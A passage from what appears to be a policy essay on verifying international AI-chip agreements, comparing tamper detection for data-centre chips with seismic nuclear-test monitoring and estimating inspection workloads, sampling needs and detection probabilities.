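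Power measurements could settle more cases. A chip without power cannot compute, so a trusted meter that reads zero throughout the silence rules out hidden use. Inspectors would also need an intact seal or camera footage to rule out removal or alteration. A chip that draws full power while silent deserves early attention, although it may just have lost its network connection.

Measuring each chip separately is expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters might cover a whole site, while precise readings for single chips may require extra devices inside every server. Metering each rack is a compromise, but in a rack of 32 chips, each chip accounts for only about 3% of the chips' combined power, and normal changes in workload could hide that.

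### A damaged seal

Unlike a sensor, a seal does not record when it broke. If inspectors check it every 90 days, the damage could have happened at any time since the last visit. If the room has five cooling failures a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given 90-day period is about 71%, so finding one in the log is hardly evidence that heat damaged the seal. Photographing the seal every day would shorten the period to one day and reduce the chance of a coincidence to about 1.4%.

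Damage to many seals from the same delivery suggests rough transport or bad adhesive. Damage to one seal in a rack whose other seals are intact is harder to explain that way. A repair may explain it, if the operator recorded the repair before anyone noticed the damage.

In the end someone may have to examine the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, covers random inspections, scheduled inspections and inspections prompted by signs of tampering. The methods include X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical tests. Inspectors could compare the results with measurements of the same chip from the day it was installed. A match would be evidence only against tampering that the tests could detect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says there is "clearly a limit" to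 how thorough on-site inspections can be.

### Reference sets from fault records and staged tampering

Operators already have large records of benign faults. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study that covers two clusters over 11 months and more than 150 million GPU hours. But operators keep these records to restore service quickly, so they are incomplete for other purposes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), for example, analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs and covers only failures, such as a GPU dropping out of its server, that produce a certain type of error code. Damaged seals and false triggers of tamper sensors would need separate records.

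The records also go out of date quickly. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. In Meta's training runs, faults in devices attached to the servers' internal data links were negligible in one version of the system and caused 18% of interruptions in the next. A boundary based on last year's chips could be as misleading for newer ones as the Nevada formula was for Semipalatinsk.

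Governments may not want to share the records because, as Daley points out, patterns of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Inspectors might have to build a separate reference set at each site from the first months of monitoring, and hope that nobody tampers with the chips during that time.

Almost no records of deliberate tampering exist, so testers would have to stage it. They would disturb sensors, remove chips and open sealed cases on test hardware, and mix these incidents with ordinary faults. Analysts would then apply the screening rule without knowing which incidents were staged tampering. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta did something similar for faults alone. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

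The number of staged cases limits what testers can conclude. If the rule wrongly cleared none of 119 staged cases, they could be 95% confident that it would wrongly clear fewer than 2.5% of similar cases, because 0.975¹¹⁹ is about 0.05. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need 299 cases with no errors. Both figures apply only to the kinds of tampering that the testers tried, just as the figures for explosions apply only to the kinds of explosion in the reference set. A full account of the trials might help someone cheat, so a jointly trusted panel could protect the methods and publish the conclusions with their uncertainty, as Daley suggests for sensitive assessments.

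### Declared maintenance

Repairs break seals, trigger sensors and stop chips from reporting. Operators could declare repairs in advance, as mines do for some blasts. A useful declaration would give the server, the time, the serial numbers of the parts and the reason for the work. The technician would fit a new numbered seal in front of a camera.

There would be many declarations. *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If those rates refer to servers, a fleet of 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

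A declaration is only the operator's claim, so it should not clear an anomaly by itself, but it gives inspectors details to check. If the operator reports replacing a chip because its memory failed, the independent log should show errors before the repair, the power should drop at the stated time, and the old chip should be available for examination. A mismatch might be a clerical error, but it would give inspectors a specific question to ask.

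Inspectors could also attend some repairs without warning. Baker gives a formula for random sampling that applies here. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one of *M* false cases among *N*, inspectors need to check about

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*).

If 5% of declared repairs were false, inspectors who attended 45 declared repairs would have a 90% chance of being present for at least one false repair, provided that the operator could not cancel it when they arrived.

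Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a fault rate for the auditing equipment and become suspicious if faults exceed it. They could also set a rate for the monitored chips. A site that declared twice as many repairs as similar sites would have to explain why, even if each repair looked ordinary.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Suppose that a fleet of 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has the same rate. Its 12,500 servers would have

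12,500 × 2.3 / 1,000 ≈ 29 interruptions a day, or about 10,500 a year.

Assume that each interruption makes one chip stop reporting and that none is tampering. Three more assumptions are needed to sort them:

- 22.7% of the silences are too short to consider. This is ByteDance's share of failures that a restart on the same hardware fixed.
- For 10% of the rest, inspectors have no usable independent record. This is a guess.
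- Measurements clear 70% of the cases that inspectors can test, which is the rate in Vienna.

The last figure may be too low for chips, which sit in buildings full of instruments. Meta's engineers found a cause for 99% of their interruptions. Inspectors are unlikely to do better, because Meta's engineers had full access to their own systems and no reason to suspect deception. The second column uses 99% instead and keeps the other assumptions the same.

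| Category | 70% of tested cases cleared | 99% of tested cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 2,380 | 2,380 |
| Insufficient data | 810 | 810 |
| Screened out | 5,110 | 7,230 |
| Not screened out | 2,190 | 70 |
| **Unresolved (insufficient data or not screened out)** | **3,000** | **880** |

With the better tests, nearly all the unresolved cases lack usable records, so more reliable logging would help far more than another test.

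If inspectors examined every unresolved chip, they would have about 58 a week in the first case and 17 in the second. One visit a week might be enough if the whole fleet were at a single site. If it were spread over ten sites, weekly visits to each would add up to 520 a year, compared with the roughly 2,900 inspections a year that the IAEA carries out worldwide, by Baker's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

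Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about 200 times as many as in the fleet of 100,000. At the same rates, inspectors would have between 180,000 and 610,000 chips to examine each year, whereas the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals. These totals leave out anomalies from sensors and seals. If each chip's tamper sensor triggered falsely once in 50 years, the fleet of 100,000 would have another 2,000 anomalies a year.

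The fault rate is uncertain too. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 29,200 a year. Using that rate would multiply every number in the table by about 2.8.

Inspectors could reduce the work by examining a random sample of the unresolved cases. If 100 of the 3,000 were tampering, inspectors would need to examine 68 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to Baker's formula and assuming that they always recognise tampering when they examine a chip. They would need to examine 690 if ten were tampering, and 2,700 if only one was.

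## Where AI chips differ from earthquakes

The fleet estimate used the clearance rate from nuclear test monitoring in Vienna, but the real rate for chips could be much higher or lower because chips differ from earthquakes. Someone who tampers with a chip has more ways to hide the tampering than a nuclear tester has to hide a test, and inspectors have no past cases of tampering to learn from. But inspectors can take a chip away and examine it. A serious violation would also probably need thousands of chips, so they could miss nearly all the altered chips and still detect the violation.

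### Imitated faults

A nuclear tester can weaken the seismic waves by decoupling, but can't stop the explosion from pushing outward. Someone tampering with a chip has more control over how the result looks, and could choose a fault that inspectors see often. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated AI circuits altered by a dishonest manufacturer to work correctly at first and then wear out early, as if from natural ageing.

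Imitation makes tampering harder to tell from faults, and better statistics can't fix that. In the earlier bell-curve illustration of false alarms, imitation moves the tampering curve towards the fault curve. If the curves coincide, a rule that clears 70% of faults also clears 70% of tampered chips, and moving the cut changes both figures equally.

Inspectors should therefore rely on measurements that a tamperer can't fake without defeating the purpose of the tampering, such as power use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the consumption of an Nvidia H100 at about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server but not the cooling. Suppose 2,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 stopped reporting and the operator said they had failed, but they were still running. They would draw about 2 megawatts, or 2% of the fleet's power, and common billing meters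 are accurate to 0.5% or better. The meters would not help if the operator admitted that the chips were running but lied about what they were computing.

Inspectors could also make imitation harder by randomly choosing which racks get extra sensors each week. Both sides could then know how the sensors work without the operator knowing where they will be.

### Reference sets that age

The rock between a test site and a station hardly changes, so a recording from 1990 is still a good comparison. But a new generation of AI chips arrives every year or two and brings new faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Its most vulnerable hardware component was a control processor that Nvidia had recently introduced. Of the 112 errors the team lists for the newest chips,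 the H100s, 70 had a code that Nvidia's manual did not describe in detail, so an inspector who saw it could not have said whether it was normal.

The rate of faulty chips can differ widely even within one generation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that on two Google platforms of the same generation, 345 and 1,857 chips per million gave wrong results without any error message. Better testing on one platform may explain some of the gap, but an inspector who took either figure as normal for the generation would badly misjudge the other platform.

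Individual chips change too. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that some servers passed their initial checks but began to fail them after use in training. A chip's measurements may therefore differ from those taken on installation day even if no one has tampered with it.

Manufacturers could build part of the reference set for a new generation of chips before it ships, by simulating faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) introduced faults into a simulated GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time, and recorded how they corrupted its calculations. Seismologists can't yet simulate explosions this way because they can't reliably calculate the S waves. Simulating a chip requires an accurate model of its design, and doesn't cover cracked seals or failed cables. For seals and sensors, inspectors could buy spare units of each model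 and break them by heating them, dropping them and forcing them open.

### Faults that arrive together

Eight system-wide outages interrupted the Illinois supercomputer in 855 days, or about one every 107 days. Cui and colleagues attribute three to the network, two to the file system, two to maintenance, one to a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and none to GPU errors. If all 100,000 chips in the fleet were at one site, a single outage could produce 100,000 silences at once, compared with about 10,500 in a year of ordinary interruptions. A faulty update to the chips' built-in software (firmware) could have a similar effect.

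Earthquakes also come in clusters, as they did after the Tōhoku earthquake of 2011. But nobody can schedule a large earthquake to hide a nuclear test, whereas an operator decides when to install an update. Inspectors should therefore not clear every chip just because the outage has a known cause. When the chips come back online, inspectors could check the identity and seals of a random sample. Operators could also update a few racks first, leaving the other chips unaffected for comparison.

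Shared causes can also make a reference set seem more informative than it is. If one bad update triggers 10,000 tamper sensors, inspectors gain 10,000 records but only one example of a bad update. Koch's extra stations for the 2009 North Korean test had the same weakness, because they all lay in one direction.

### No record of tampering to learn from

Chip inspectors have no equivalent of the Cold War nuclear tests to learn from. There is no international agreement on monitoring AI chips yet, so there is no public record of anyone tampering with chips to evade one. The known cases involve smuggling. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

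Fortune (2026) reported an earlier case in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse after sending the real ones to China. The smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the dummies' boxes, and the dummies later passed an audit by the US Department of Commerce. If this is true, checking labels was not enough. Having a few servers run a calculation would probably have exposed the fakes.

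The research group Epoch AI has built a database of alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 and adjusted the total for false allegations and missed cases. It made a separate estimate from resales inside China, and the two ranges overlap substantially. These estimates help show how many chips go missing, but not what a tampered chip looks like. The database also leaves out attempts known to have failed, from which inspectors could learn which checks work.

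This gap makes sorting harder, and staged tampering can fill only part of it. A future agreement could at least require inspectors to record confirmed cases and failed attempts and share them with all parties.

### Who controls the data

In 1997 Norway and Britain could check the American suspicion about the Kara Sea because they had the same seismic data. In a data centre, by contrast, the operator may control the building, the network and the logs. Even an honest operator can't fully check those logs. Cui and colleagues could not verify how Nvidia's driver records GPU errors, because the driver is proprietary. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side might distrust the operator and the other might distrust the manufacturer.

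*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using separate monitoring devices with a simple, open design that both sides have checked. Each side could scan the devices and take a random sample apart. But many of these devices don't exist yet, and nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state.

Electricity meters outside the site may be the nearest equivalent to a foreign seismic station. In British Columbia, the power company compared the electricity entering parts of its grid with the amounts on customers' meters. This helped it find cannabis farms that were stealing power, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. But a government can control its own power company, so foreign inspectors would need meters they trust.

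### Examining the chip itself

Test-ban inspectors might have to search 1,000 square kilometres for a buried cavity. Chip inspectors can remove the suspect object and put it under an X-ray machine. This is probably their greatest advantage, but experience at Google suggests that they shouldn't expect an answer every time. Google sent less than 10% of its detected defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis. Mitra and colleagues report these results:

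| Result | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer could not reproduce the problem | 36% |
| Chip had passed the manufacturer's tests when new but now failed them | 29% |
| Defect that the original tests had missed | 28% |
| Chip damaged on the way | 7% |

If the same 36% share applied to the fleet's 880 to 3,000 unresolved chips, 320 to 1,080 a year would remain unexplained. Google chose unusual cases, so the share could be lower for ordinary faults.

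Many faults also appear too rarely for a short test to find. The median defective AI chip in Google's training runs gave a wrong result about once in 1,090 hours of checking. If the errors came at random, a week of continuous checking would have a 14% chance of catching an error.

However, inspectors need to know whether someone has altered a chip, not why it failed, and an alteration may remain visible even when a fault does not recur. Examining chips on site, or moving them in sealed packages with both sides present, would reduce the risk of damage that destroys the evidence. If companies document every transfer from the factory onwards, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, inspectors can also check that they have the right chip.

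Signs that someone has opened the hardware may have an innocent explanation. TechRadar describes Chinese workshops that repair Nvidia chips the company can't legally service there. One workshop handles about 200 a month. If such chips later came under an agreement, some would already have replaced parts and no official repair record. Inspectors would have to photograph and measure the chips when the agreement first covered them, and could detect only changes made after that.

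### Sensors and inspections by design

Seismologists must use the signals that the Earth transmits, but governments that agree to monitor chips can change the chips, the enclosures and the rules for using them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of calculations to make AI work easier to tell from other work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that existing methods could yield a basic tamper-evident enclosure for data centres within one to three years, and recommends that outside experts try to defeat the design first.

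Inspections can also be routine. Under the test ban, a government has to name a suspect event and win 30 votes. Chip inspectors could draw serial numbers by lot, which accuses nobody. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists steps that inspectors could take after an ambiguous finding:

1. ask for clarification;
2. investigate the chips, site or staff concerned more closely;
3. use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
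4. in an extreme case, demand that the operator switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation.

Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that nobody could gain by committing many small violations that were each hard to prove.

### One altered chip or thousands

A single nuclear test breaks the treaty and may teach the tester something useful, but a single altered chip can do very little computing. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2,000 H100s the same time, or one H100 about 4,000 years.

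This changes the error rate that inspectors can tolerate. If each altered chip escapes detection with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *K* altered chips is

1 − *m*^*K*.

The table shows the highest *m* that still gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching the violation. The last column gives the number of chips they would have to pick at random from the fleet of 100,000 and examine, assuming they always recognise an altered chip.

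| Violation | Altered chips | Tolerable miss rate per chip | Random examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered chip | 1 | 5% | 95,000 |
| Run of 10²⁵ operations | 200 | 98.5% | about 1,500 |
| Run of 10²⁶ operations | 2,000 | 99.85% | about 150 |
| Run of 10²⁷ operations | 20,000 | 99.985% | 14 |

For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 150 examinations would be far less work than following up 880 to 3,000 unresolved anomalies. Inspectors would need about 900 examinations a year to have the same chance of catching the run within its first two months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) found that larger training runs need fewer samples, and that monitoring runs of 10²⁵ operations or more might take an organisation about the size of the IAEA.

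Imitating ordinary faults also works less well at this scale. Suppose that 2,000 altered chips each stop reporting once in a year, and that these gaps in reporting look exactly like ordinary faults. In the fleet example with the 70% clearance rate, the unresolved list would contain about 570 of them along with the 3,000 benign cases. Inspectors who examined 18 chips from that list at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

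These figures assume that whether inspectors miss one altered chip is independent of whether they miss another. If a violator alters every chip in the same way, and the inspectors' equipment can't detect that alteration, the inspectors will miss all 2,000. If there is a 20% chance of such a blind spot, their chance of success can't exceed 80%, however many chips they examine. Inspectors would do better to add a different kind of test than to examine more chips with the same one.

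How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what a government stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result that cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is less than

gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance. Raising that chance to 99% only doubles the number of random examinations needed.

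The number of chips in a serious violation may also fall, because dangerous capabilities may come to need less computing, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn. They expect this to weaken the monitoring of known chips less than the search for hidden ones, because inspectors can watch each known chip individually. Random sampling is less robust, because inspectors have to examine about ten times as many chips if a violation needs a tenth as many. The search for hidden chips has the same problem on a larger scale. Parshall estimates that finding one of the 16-chip sites in a hidden network would take about 2,600 random building inspections a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but 24,000 for a run of 10²⁵.

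In some cases a single altered chip would still matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a powerful AI model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. The chip could also be a trial that, like a nuclear test, was valuable for what the violator learned. The paper notes that manufacturers usually can't fix flaws in a chip's hardware after production, so a method that worked once might work on every chip of that model. Inspectors who find one altered chip should therefore examine others of the same model, even if that chip could have done little harm.

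### Does the seismic model mislead?

A serious argument against copying the seismic model at all is that nobody knows how measurements from tampered chips vary, and a tamperer can change them after learning the screening rule. The seismic data centre can presume an explosion and test that presumption because seismologists know how waves from real explosions vary. For chips, a claim that a rule wrongly clears 2.5% of violations would have little basis. A carefully altered chip might also produce no anomaly, so inspectors who followed up anomalies would spend their time on broken hardware and never look at the altered chips. On this view, inspectors should work like auditors, counting the chips, examining a random sample and leaving most anomalies to the repair staff.

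Much of this is right, but it weakens the statistical tests more than the screening rule. A trusted power meter that reads zero rules out hidden computing, however much the tamperer knows about the rule. Inspectors can conclude this without examples of tampering, just as seismologists can screen out a very deep event without examples of explosions.

Even with random examinations, the fleet would have thousands of silences a year, and a government that distrusted the operator could present any of them as evidence of cheating, much as the United States did with a small earthquake in 1997. Screening would give both sides an agreed way to dismiss most of these cases, which makes it more useful for preventing false accusations, although random examinations are better at catching a large violation.
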